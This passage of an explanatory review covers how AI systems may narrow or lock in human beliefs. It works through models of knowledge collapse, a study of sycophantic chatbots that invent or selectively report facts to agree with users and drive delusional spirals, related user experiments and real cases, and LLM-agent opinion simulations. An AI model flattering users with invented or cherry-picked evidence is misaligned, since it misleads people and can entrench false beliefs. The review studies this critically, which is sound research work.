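The equations also show how such an editor could make separate groups more alike. Without the AI, two camps that never talk to each other, each with a single shared opinion, would keep those opinions for ever. With the same values of *s* and *d*, the distance between their opinions shrinks by 19%, because the AI moves both camps' posts towards the same point. The camps converge without exchanging any evidence, but this is not the feedback loop in the lock-in hypothesis, because the AI's bias is fixed and does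 not depend on these users.

### When people stop looking for themselves

In all these models, the AI has no effect on how much evidence people collect. But in practice, a gardener who can ask a chatbot may not bother to sow a test tray, which leaves less evidence to average.

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates a population of agents in a world where the best behaviour has a 1% chance of changing at each step. An agent can try to find that behaviour alone, which carries a penalty and often fails, or copy another agent or an AI without penalty. After every step, the simulation resets the AI to match the population's average. Agents with the right behaviour are more likely to survive, and new agents inherit the survivors' way of learning.

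The population was no better adapted than one in which everybody learned alone. Copying spread because it took less effort than learning, but the more agents copied, the fewer discovered what had changed, and the AI's information became as out of date as everyone else's. Reducing the effort of using the AI, relative to copying other agents, didn't alter the result. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), the AI does help if people can learn for themselves after copying has failed.

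In the model in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, general knowledge eventually disappears if people readily cut back their own efforts to learn and the AI's personal advice is accurate enough, even though the advice stays good. Better pooling of human-generated knowledge always helps in this model. This is consistent with the case against a global AI, because the knowledge being pooled is what people have found out for themselves, while the global AI pools beliefs that it has already influenced. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the collapse depends on how far people cut back, which Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar don't measure, and on the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge.

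Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people. Language models tend to produce typical content, so people who rely on them may see less and less unusual content. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that chatbots are becoming easier to consult than alternatives such as libraries.

In Peterson's model, the truth is a bell-shaped distribution with fairly thick tails. People decide whether finding something new is worth it to them, and whatever they find becomes public. The public estimates the distribution from the 100 most recent samples, so older discoveries drop out unless somebody makes them again. About 7% of samples from the true distribution lie more than two units from the centre. If people sampled only from a source that left those out, the public would soon forget that such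 cases existed.

The average could stay exactly right throughout, in which case the learning gap in the DeGroot version would be zero. But gardeners who all correctly believe that the bean takes thirteen days on average might still dig up a healthy tray on day seventeen, because nobody remembered that a few trays take that long.

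## One user and an agreeable chatbot

The models so far pass beliefs around a group. But one person can also become sure of something false by talking to a single chatbot that nobody ever retrains, if the chatbot tends to agree with her. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, describe how this could happen. (Max Kleiman-Weiner also helped to write *The Lock-in Hypothesis*.)

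The model of one user and an agreeable chatbot was built to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who started using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025 and within weeks believed he was living in a false universe. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which people became highly confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. These cases can't show how common the problem is, or whether the chatbot's agreeableness caused it. The model can be used to test whether agreeableness alone would be enough to cause it.

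### One round of conversation

Suppose the gardener wants to know whether soaking her bean overnight helps it or harms it. In fact it helps, but she starts out thinking that the two answers are equally likely. Each round of her conversation has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% sure that soaking does harm, she says so 60% of the time.
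2. The bot draws two relevant pieces of data, such as the results of two growers' trials. If soaking helps, each trial favours soaking with probability 3/5. If it harms, the probability is 2/5.
3. The bot reports one result. An impartial reply truthfully gives one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever result would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if the bot has to invent it.
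4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

The share of replies that are sycophantic is π, which here has nothing to do with circles. If the bot's first reply is a trial that went badly for soaked beans, her belief that soaking does harm becomes

$$\frac{\tfrac35\times\tfrac12}{\tfrac35\times\tfrac12+\tfrac25\times\tfrac12} = 0.6$$

A second such reply raises her confidence to 69%. Each reply either multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so her confidence depends only on how many more replies have supported one side than the other. A lead of twelve is enough for 99% confidence.

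Her arithmetic is correct for an honest source. But a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed with whatever she said, so its agreement is not evidence about beans. Counting it as a trial result is much the same mistake she made when she counted the chatbot's echo as a second tray.

### A hundred rounds

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user ever reached 99% confidence in the false answer. Even at π = 0.1, this happened significantly more often than with an impartial bot. At π = 1, it happened in half of the conversations.

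They also simulated a bot that errs at random. The same share of its replies are unreliable, but those replies give a random result regardless of the user's opinion. The sycophantic bot caused more spirals than this one at every value of π above zero, so false information alone doesn't account for the effect.

Chandra and colleagues present most of their rates as graphs, so the percentages in this table come from solving their equations for a user who suspects nothing. All except the 50% are approximate. The last column is for a sycophantic bot that can report only true results.

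| Share of replies that are sycophantic or random (π) | Sycophantic bot | Bot that errs at random | Sycophantic bot limited to true results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 5% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 23% | 15% |

At π = 1, the replies contain no information about the world, so users are as likely to end up certain of one answer as of the other. The equations imply that about a quarter of users end up certain of the opposite of what they first said, because a user is only 60% sure after one reply and may well voice the opposite opinion next time. Chandra and colleagues' claim that the first opinion a user expresses decides the outcome is therefore only roughly true.

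A false belief sustains itself only if π is above one sixth. Someone who is almost certain that soaking does harm will say so nearly every time. All of the sycophantic replies will support her, and so will 40% of the impartial ones. If more than a sixth of the replies are sycophantic, most replies support her and her confidence tends to keep growing. If fewer are, she eventually comes to believe the truth, though possibly not within 100 rounds. Unlike in the one-user case of the trust-matrix model, a false belief can sustain itself here even if nobody inflates anyone's stated confidence.

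It is hard to say where real chatbots fall on this scale. As a rough guide, Chandra and colleagues cite measurements by Fanous and colleagues that put sycophancy at 50–70% in several leading models. But Iyer (2025) explains in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that this figure includes cases where the model gave way to a user who was right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports that the models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. Neither figure measures how a chatbot selects evidence, which is what π represents, but the row for π = 0.5 may well be too pessimistic.

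### A bot that tells only the truth

One possible remedy is to stop the bot from inventing results. A sycophantic reply then gives whichever of the two real results better supports the user's opinion. This helps a lot (see the last column of the table), because sometimes both results contradict her opinion and the bot has to report one of them.

The remedy doesn't remove the effect because the bot can still choose which trial to report. If soaking helps, a randomly chosen trial suggests that it does harm 40% of the time, but at least one of two trials does so 64% of the time. A user who keeps saying that soaking does harm will therefore hear mostly unfavorable results from a fully sycophantic bot, all of them true. For a false belief to sustain itself, π now has to exceed about 0.42.

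How well this remedy works depends heavily on the number of results the bot can choose from, which Chandra and colleagues set at two for convenience. With five results, the bot could find one that pointed the wrong way 92% of the time, and with ten, 99.4%. A real chatbot can draw on far more than ten facts about most disputed questions, so restricting it to true statements might achieve much less than it did in the simulation.

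### A user who expects flattery

The other remedy is to tell users about sycophancy. The informed user in the simulation knows exactly how the bot works, except for the value of π. She starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then learns about π and the beans at the same time.

In the first round, she expects half of all replies to be sycophantic. Suppose she says that soaking does harm, and the bot agrees. If she is right, the bot had an 80% chance of agreeing, because all of the sycophantic half and three-fifths of the impartial half would agree. If she is wrong, it had a 70% chance. Agreement therefore raises her belief only from 50% to 53%. If the bot contradicts her, she knows the reply was impartial and gives it full weight, which makes her 60% sure that soaking helps.

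Spirals were much rarer among informed users, but for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5 they were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot. They became less common again from 0.6 up, because users can tell when a bot nearly always agrees. They then ignore it and remain unsure. A moderately sycophantic bot is harder to dismiss because many of its replies are informative.

Combining the remedies didn't eliminate spirals either. With a truthful bot and an informed user, the rate of spirals was above the impartial baseline when π was 0.2 or higher. Truthful bots misled informed users more often than bots that invented facts did, probably because, as Chandra and colleagues suggest, a biased selection of real facts leaves fewer signs of sycophancy than invented facts do.

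The remaining danger is small, though. The informed user has an accurate picture of how her source behaves, so her confidence is calibrated. It follows that she can reach 99% confidence in the false answer in no more than about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over all the values of π she considers possible. The rate can be above this average for some values only if it is below it for others. The paper's title is therefore a little misleading, because the high rates occur for a user who reasons perfectly from a false assumption about the bot. Chandra and colleagues reply, in effect, that even a rate of 0.1% would affect a million people among a billion users.

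Real users may also benefit less from a warning than the simulated user does. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but they kept spiralling.

### What happened when people talked to chatbots

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* includes an experiment similar to the case of the truthful bot. Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but people often guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and saw another sequence from a chatbot.

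Participants' confidence in their guesses rose by 9.5 points when the chatbot chose sequences that fitted both the guess and the true rule, and by 5.4 points when they used ordinary GPT-5.1. It fell by 56.8 points when the sequences were random sets of even numbers, because many of them contradicted the guess. Of the participants who saw random sequences, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used ordinary GPT-5.1.

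Most of the difference in confidence came from the random sequences, which sharply lowered participants' confidence. The agreeable chatbots raised it only modestly. The puzzle also lasted only three rounds, and participants had nothing at stake.

Political opinions moved less. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants briefly discussed subjects such as gun control or abortion with a chatbot, while a control group talked about owning cats and dogs, according to Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (2026). Hedrih noted in January 2026 that the work had not yet been peer reviewed. Iyer reports that chatbots instructed to validate people's views made those views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points.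 Disagreeable chatbots made views 2.28 points less extreme, and GPT without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity.

One of the three experiments compared chatbots that offered facts with chatbots that only validated or challenged the user. Views became more extreme because of one-sided facts, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. This supports Chandra and colleagues' emphasis on selectively presented facts. Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, much like the unsuspecting user in the model.

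*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports effects that look far larger. In one experiment, 804 people read about a personal conflict and then saw an AI's verdict on it. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants who got sycophantic replies rated themselves as more in the right than those whose AI didn't take their side, by about two points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and one point in the second. Because every group got AI replies, the experiments can't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people surer and how much from the other replies making them less sure.

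Cheng and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version in *Science*, with 2,405 participants in three experiments. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, telling participants that a reply came from an AI did not change the effect. Telling them the reply might be flattery would be a stronger warning, so this result doesn't rule out the second remedy.

The best evidence against the model comes from an experiment that did include a group without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, ranging from investing money to sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported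 the user's leaning. The figure was 77% for a second version instructed to make users feel confident in their leaning.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned one way and those who had leaned the other. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic one had no significant effect (−0.03). Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap.

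A user who took every consideration at face value would have moved further in the direction she was leaning, but the informed user might not have. If she gave each supporting consideration as little weight as she gave agreement in her first round, and each opposing one as much as she gave contradiction, the two sides would balance when about 75% of the considerations supported her leaning. At 62% she would move away from her leaning, and at 77% she would hardly move. This matches the results, but the weights come from a different kind of problem, so the match could be a coincidence. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people may allow for flattery, and that they may not have thought of the opposing points before.

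The ordinary chatbot made people surer of their final choice by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a right answer and 0.12 in tasks without one. Some of that confidence was justified, because errors fell by 0.12 standard deviations in the tasks with a right answer. The more sycophantic version raised certainty further but reduced errors by less, although the difference in errors wasn't always statistically significant. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that confidence rose more than the evidence justified, and it appeared without any push towards extremes.

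None of these experiments comes close to testing a spiral. In the model, even a bot that agreed every time would need twelve rounds to take the user to 99%, but the chats in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment averaged about nine messages in total. The documented cases involve conversations over days or weeks, sometimes with chatbots that may have been more sycophantic than usual, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew.

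### Many users, each in a private loop

Suppose a thousand gardeners all begin undecided about soaking, and each talks to her own fully sycophantic bot. About 500 end up almost certain that soaking helps and about 500 almost certain that it harms, so the average belief that it helps is still about 50%. Belief diversity has grown from zero to nearly the maximum possible for a yes-or-no question, whereas the lock-in hypothesis predicts that people become more alike.

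The average also does not change in Batista and Griffiths' analysis, in which the bot makes up typical examples of whatever hypothesis the user states. If users state hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs, the examples they receive, taken together, exactly match what they expected.

The bot in Chandra and colleagues' model has a stronger effect than that, because it always reports the most favourable result rather than a typical one. If all the gardeners start out leaning the same way, it can bring them to the same conclusion. Suppose each is 77% sure that soaking does harm, perhaps because they have read the same book. With fully sycophantic bots, about 97% of them would end up certain of it. They would seem to have reached a consensus through independent conversations, although the bots had only amplified a prejudice they already shared.

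Personalisation could strengthen the feedback loop between a user and an agreeable chatbot. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compared models' replies with and without personal information about the user. In debates about opinions, the personalised replies were more open to the user's view in about 70% of comparisons. When one of the models received neutral text instead of personal information, the figure was about 50%, the rate expected by chance.

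Private loops could also influence the shared one. If a developer trains the next version on the gardeners' conversations, the training data will contain far more confident statements than it would have before, even though no new trials support them. These statements won't favour either answer overall if the gardeners have split evenly, but nearly all of them will support the same answer if the gardeners began with the same leaning.

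## Simulations with language-model agents

Studying the shared loop in real users would require years of conversations and a record of what the users believed throughout. Qiu and colleagues instead had language models play the users, which is quicker. Their simulation follows the trust-matrix example of one language model and many users, but the participants exchange short opinions in English rather than numerical estimates.

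### A hundred agents and an authority

Each of the 100 agents runs on GPT-4.1-Nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, and holds one opinion of fewer than ten words on a contested question. In every round, the agents consult an "authority", which is also GPT-4.1-Nano, although a table in the appendix lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead. The agents' instructions describe the authority as an expert on the topic, but it gets its opinions from the agents.

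The four questions come from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. One is about public discourse since Donald Trump's first election, and another is whether population decline is good for future generations. The other two are whether the Supreme Court's election-spending ruling in *Citizens United* was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis.

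A round has four steps:

1. The authority receives one agent's opinion and a list of opinions from the group. It has to choose the existing opinion that best represents its own view.
2. The agent receives the authority's opinion, a reminder that the authority has expertise, and a phrase that sets its trust, such as "moderately high".
3. The agent states its updated opinion. It must take an unambiguous stance and may not reply that the issue is complex.
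4. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scores the new opinion from 0 to 1.

Qiu's team used Grok-3, a model made by xAI, to find the dimension on which the opinions varied most and to pick out an extreme statement for each end of the scale. On the Ginsburg question, one extreme is that her refusal to retire was catastrophic and did irreparable damage to her legacy. The other is that staying was a personal choice that doesn't diminish her legacy.

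### Turning scores into an entropy

To track belief diversity, Qiu and colleagues calculate an entropy from the agents' scores in each round. They first place a small bell curve over every agent's score and add the curves together. This gives a smooth estimate of how opinions are distributed, and the entropy measures how spread out it is:

$$f(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\varphi_h(s-s_j),\qquad H=-\int f(s)\,\ln f(s)\,ds$$

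Here *n* is the number of agents, *s<sub>j</sub>* is the score of agent *j*, and φ<sub>h</sub> is a bell curve centred on zero whose standard deviation is *h*, the bandwidth. The appendix gives the formula without a value for *h*. With a bandwidth of 0.05, a calculation by hand gives these values for four imaginary groups:

| Scores of the group | Standard deviation | Kernel entropy |
|---|---|---|
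| One broad hump centred on 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.16 |
| Two equal camps, at exactly 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.40 | −0.88 |
| One narrow hump centred on 0.9 | 0.02 | −1.50 |
| Everyone at exactly 0.9 | 0 | −1.58 |

The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, so only the differences between the rows are informative. But even those differences depend on the bandwidth, and a smaller bandwidth would make the drop in entropy from the broad hump to the narrow one look bigger.

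The second row shows a weakness of the measure. Two camps at opposite ends of the scale have lower entropy than one broad, moderate group, although their members disagree far more. Entropy falls whenever opinions bunch together, whether in one place or two, so a fall could also mean that a group was splitting. Ruling that out requires looking at the scores themselves.

### Where the groups ended up

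On all four topics, the entropy fell and the group gathered near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. The agents in the Ginsburg run started in two camps, with an average score of about 0.5. After 200 rounds they agreed closely, with scores clustered around 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report that groups converged near the ends of the scale in eight runs, across different topics and starting opinions.

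Qiu's team describes the result as convergence on extreme viewpoints, but 0.9 is extreme only relative to the statements that Grok-3 picked out. One of the two Ginsburg statements is a polite verdict that a chatbot might give on almost any public figure. If 0.9 is at that statement's end of the scale, the group's opinions became blander. The team also saw some agents retreat to hedged positions. In one case, the blame for the state of public discourse shifted from Trump's lies to "societal, political, and media factors".

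### What the design can test

This simulation can test only one of the hypothesis's three claims, convergence. None of the four questions has an agreed true answer, so it can't show that a group has settled on a false one. Agents also get no new evidence after the start, so the simulation can't show whether they would resist any. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to give agents both an authority and new evidence.

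They also say that the simulations show increased confidence, but the score from 0 to 1 measures where an opinion lies between two statements, not how sure the agent is. Agents that must take an unambiguous stance will sound sure in any case, and because they aren't allowed to call the issue complex, the middle of the scale may empty even without feedback.

Two earlier versions did record confidence. In both, the agents were simple programs that applied Bayes' rule, and only the authority was a language model. In one, the agents estimated an unknown number. They converged on a wrong value and were too sure of it, much as the equations predict. In the other, they gave the probability that a statement was true. For the statement that Barack Obama is a good president, the group started at around 50% and became very confident at 89%. These versions show that a language model can take the hub's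 place in the equations. They provide little evidence about whether people would become overconfident, because the researchers programmed the agents' updating rule.

According to the paper, the authority in the main version reads all the agents' opinions and broadcasts one summary to everyone. But in each of the five printed transcripts, it receives only five group opinions alongside the agent's own, and it gives each agent a different answer. This looks more like a go-between that passes on opinions from a small sample than like the hub in the trust-matrix model.

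One transcript contains an example of an echo. An agent believes that Ginsburg's choice not to retire was selfish, and it receives the authority's opinion as the same sentence. The agent cites "the authority's confirmation" and concludes that Ginsburg failed her ideals. The sentence might be the agent's own opinion coming back or the opinion of another agent who agreed, and the agent can't tell which from the message.

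Another agent began by thinking that Ginsburg had lost her legacy through pride. It had only "slightly elevated" trust in the authority, but a single sentence about her resilience and dedication, with no argument in it, reversed its view. The trust phrases also have no numerical value, and Qiu and colleagues don't compare trusting groups with sceptical ones, so the simulation doesn't test the threshold at a loop strength of 1.

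The most important omission is that Qiu's team don't describe a control run in which agents reconsidered their opinions without an authority, or with one that couldn't see the group's opinions. If the groups had converged in such a run too, the loop wouldn't be the cause.

### How much agreement random copying would produce

Without a control, a simple calculation that isn't in the paper can provide a rough comparison. It uses a standard formula from population genetics for how variety disappears from a small population by chance.

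Suppose there is no authority and no agent has a reason for anything it believes. In each round, every agent picks one of the 100 agents at random (possibly itself) and adopts the opinion that agent held. Any two agents have a 1 in 100 chance of copying the same one, and then they agree. Otherwise, they are as likely to disagree as two different agents were in the previous round. On average, the chance *D* that two agents disagree therefore falls by 1% a round:

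$$D_t=\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{t}D_0$$

With *N* at 100, the diversity *D* falls to about 13% of its initial value after 200 rounds, without anyone persuading anyone else. The variance of the scores falls by the same proportion on average. Two camps of 50 would take about 140 rounds, on average, to reach complete agreement.

A large loss of diversity over 200 rounds is therefore unsurprising in a group of this size. The comparison with random copying isn't exact, because real agents reword opinions and also consider their own. But the authority in the transcripts chooses one opinion from a handful, which is fairly similar to copying at random.

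The speed of convergence would be more informative than the end point. Random copying removes only about 18% of the diversity in the first 20 rounds, so a much faster fall would need another explanation. The direction would help too. If two equal camps copy at random, each is equally likely to win. If agents are even slightly more likely to copy opinions from one camp, the odds change a lot:

| Extra chance that agents copy an opinion from the favoured camp | How often the favoured camp wins |
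|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | about 73% |
| 5% | more than 99% |

A small preference in the language model could therefore decide the outcome almost every time. Researchers could detect such a preference by running the simulation many times on the same topic, with the agents evenly split at the start, and counting how often each side wins.

An abandoned design shows how easily a detail of the set-up can produce lock-in. In it, 100 simulated users shared a list of 100 statements with a chatbot tutor. Each round, every user asked the tutor about one statement, added a new statement and could move one up or down the list. The program then cut the list back to the top 100. Two of the three runs ended with nearly the whole list on a single topic. The topic was research integrity in one run, from about round 700, and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other, from about round 1,900.

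When Qiu and colleagues stopped cutting the list, the lock-in disappeared. They concluded that the cut had been the main cause, reported this openly, and rightly dropped the design. But the later design has a similar limit. Each agent can hold only one opinion, so an opinion disappears from the group when the last agent holding it switches to another. Random copying removes diversity for the same reason.

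### Consensus that depends little on where it starts

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) found that what a group of agents ended up believing depended surprisingly little on what its members believed at the start. That dependence should be stronger if agents are to stand in for people.

Their groups had 20 agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and no authority. In each of 80 rounds, every agent read the statements of its neighbours in a network and replied. The eight topics included Bitcoin, euthanasia, remote work and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. Each agent was randomly assigned to start for, against or neutral. The instructions told stubborn agents to give their own previous opinion 80% of the weight and open-minded ones 60%, so the researchers could use the DeGroot model to calculate a definite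 forecast for every group. Another model, GPT-5-nano, scored the statements, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

Agents usually reached a consensus. In 315 runs, the standard deviation of their final opinions averaged only 0.083. The wording of the instructions contributed to this. The standard deviation averaged 0.165 in 108 runs where the instructions described agents as stubborn or open-minded without giving percentages.

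The DeGroot model predicted the speed of convergence well. In theory, the number of rounds it takes for disagreement to halve is

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln|\lambda_2|}$$

where λ<sub>2</sub> is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute size, of the table of weights. A value of 0.9 gives about 6.6 rounds. The measured times closely matched the formula.

But the model failed to predict where the groups would settle. When final opinions were sorted into for, neutral and against, its forecasts were right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With only two categories, they were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

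These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. If 20 agents start with random opinions, their average will usually be close to neutral, so the DeGroot model would have predicted a neutral outcome for most groups. Its failure mainly shows that the groups didn't stay neutral. Because the starting average hardly varied, the results can't show much about its effect.

A further 150 runs provide a better test because Yazici and colleagues gave most agents the same opinion at the start. Groups that began mostly against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that began mostly in favour could still turn against it. On veganism, groups were instead drawn towards approval. Starting opinions therefore had some effect, but so did the model's bias on each topic. Yazici's team suggest that this bias came from the model's training.

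The same thing may have happened in the Ginsburg run. All 100 agents and the authority were probably copies of one model, and if that model is biased in Ginsburg's favor, the group could have moved from 0.5 to 0.9 without amplifying any of the agents' initial beliefs. That would be one-way influence from a fixed bias, like that of the AI editor Tsirtsis and colleagues studied, whereas the lock-in hypothesis requires influence in both directions.

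### Telling persuasion from the model's own bias

Two agents can end up agreeing because they persuaded each other or because both drifted towards the opinion that their model gives by default. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, used a statistical model to separate the two. Its central part can be written as

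$$\Delta x_i=\alpha\,(x_j-x_i)+\beta\,(b-x_i)$$

Here Δ*x<sub>i</sub>* is the change in agent *i*'s opinion after one round with agent *j*. The first term is the effect of the conversation, which moves the agent's opinion towards its partner's. The second is topic bias, which moves it towards *b*, a fixed position for each topic.

Suppose the agents start at −2 and +2 and the model's default position is +1. If only the first term operates, they meet at 0. If only the second operates, they both move to +1 without influencing each other. The distance between them shrinks in both cases, so distinguishing the two explanations requires measuring where the agents meet, not just how much diversity falls.

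The full version adds two other biases. An agent may agree with any statement put to it, or be drawn towards the first speaker's opening statement. All the effects can fade as the conversation goes on.

Brockers and colleagues tested six models on twelve statements, ranging from the importance of climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. They ran 25 five-round conversations for every combination of starting opinions. After each round, they asked both agents for their opinion on the original statement and on its negation, to catch agents that agreed with everything.

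Most of the change in opinion happened in the first round. In all six models, topic bias explained more of the change than any other single factor, and conversation generally ranked second. The agents often converged on roughly the opinion the model gave when it was not assigned one.

The two more capable models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, were partly an exception. The conversation tended to affect their opinions more than topic bias did, mainly because the biases were small. But these models also changed their opinions least, and pairs of Grok agents hardly moved closer together.

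The tendency to agree with any statement varied widely across models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was about as strong as topic bias. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tended to disagree instead.

On questions with a scientific consensus, such as whether the earth is flat, the default positions were close to that consensus. Brockers and colleagues note that Chuang and colleagues had earlier seen agents converge towards scientific reality. A model's bias may therefore lead a group to the truth on well-established facts. Questions about Ginsburg's legacy can't be used to test this, and simulating false lock-in would require factual questions that the model initially can't answer or gets wrong.

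### Running the group without the discussion

The most useful control, and the easiest to run, is to ask the same agents the same questions for the same number of rounds without showing them anyone else's opinion. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, did this with groups of ten agents discussing government subsidies for electric cars.

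Each agent had a short persona, such as a rural mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical. In each round, the agents wrote a statement, read everyone else's and answered a six-question survey. The researchers converted each agent's answers into a score from −1 to +1. In the control, agents only answered the survey, though they could still see their own earlier answers. The scores in every group began with a standard deviation of 0.47, and the table gives the standard deviation after 20 rounds.

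| Model | With discussion | Without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

(The paper states the last column directly for GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 5. The other four values follow from the differences it reports.)

All six groups moved closer together with discussion, but discussion did not always cause the convergence. Claude Opus 5 agents converged just as much when they heard from nobody, and Claude Sonnet 5 agents converged less with discussion than without it. GPT-4.1 agents moved apart when left alone, so discussion had a larger effect on them than their convergence alone suggests.

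Discussion had a clearer effect in a second experiment, in which Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave ten agents firm commitments, five on each side, and tested five of the models. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its side for all 20 rounds. With discussion, 60% of the Claude Opus 5 agents and 90% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents stayed on their side, as did all the GPT-4.1 agents. Interaction between agents can therefore change opinions a great deal, but the size of the change depends on the model and on how firmly the instructions fix the starting opinions.

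When agents could choose whom to listen to, GPT-4.1 agents mostly chose others with similar views, and their opinions stayed more spread out (0.44) than when all agents heard each other (0.34). With four of the other models, the agents' opinions ended up fairly close together under both arrangements. Groups that started out neutral did not split into camps with any model.

GPT-4.1, a larger relative of the model that Qiu and colleagues used, was one of the two models that kept the widest spread of opinions. This is compatible with their result, since the smaller model may behave differently and these groups had no authority. But we can't assume that opinions will converge, even within one family of models.

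Agents in the control neither wrote statements nor read those of other agents, so some of the difference between the columns may come from agents putting their views into words. Each condition also had only three to five runs, but the models ranked similarly on a second topic, the four-day working week, which makes it less likely that the differences between them are due to chance.

### How far the agents resemble people

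A researcher who used GPT-4.1 to represent the public might conclude that debate leaves people divided over electric cars, while one who used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same descriptions and questions might conclude that it brings nearly everyone together. They can't both be right about the public, and the simulations don't show which is closer. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues recommend that researchers report which model they used, much as they would report who took part in a survey, and ideally repeat the simulation with other models.

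A simulated population also has less variety than it seems to. A hundred agents with different opinions are still copies of one model, so they tend toward the same default opinions. People have different histories and no single default that they all tend toward.

People's opinions are also harder to change permanently. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the effect of a persuasive conversation had faded months later. The simulated agents replace their opinion every round, and the published prompts give them only their latest opinion, with no record of how they came to hold it, so they have no earlier view to drift back to. Brockers and colleagues leave open how their results relate to human behaviour, and the simulations are better evidence about groups of AI agents than about groups of people.

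All four studies also leave out retraining. The agents' opinions reach the model only as text in a prompt, so the model's default opinions stay the same in every round. In the lock-in hypothesis, users gradually change those defaults.

Brockers and colleagues showed that training can shift a model's default position. They collected Telegram messages about climate change, sorted them by opinion and trained five versions of Mixtral, each on 725 messages expressing one opinion. Each version's default position moved towards the opinion in its messages. Unlike the original model, the version trained on strong disagreement rejected the statement that climate change is an important issue to address.

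The training data were much more one-sided than a real mixture of conversations, and the researchers trained each version only once. To reproduce the loop, they would have to let the agents talk to the retrained model, train it again on what the agents then said, and repeat this for several rounds. They would also need a control group of agents whose model was not trained on what they said.

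## Evidence from chat logs and other field data

Unlike the agents in those simulations, ChatGPT's users may have talked to a model that had learned from them, because OpenAI can train on their conversations and has often replaced the model they talk to. Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of this feedback loop in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models.

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI collected WildChat by giving people free access to the models if they agreed to share their chats. The version Qiu's team used contains 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over a year, with a gap of about four months in the GPT-4 data. The team removed 97,809 conversations whose first 75 characters matched those of more than 75 others, because most of these came from people using the site to get free answers for their own software.

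Qiu's team tested two predictions. The first was that the concepts in users' messages would become less diverse over time. The second was that the trend in diversity would turn downward whenever a new version of GPT replaced the old one, because the new version had been trained on more recent human data.

### How the study scored diversity

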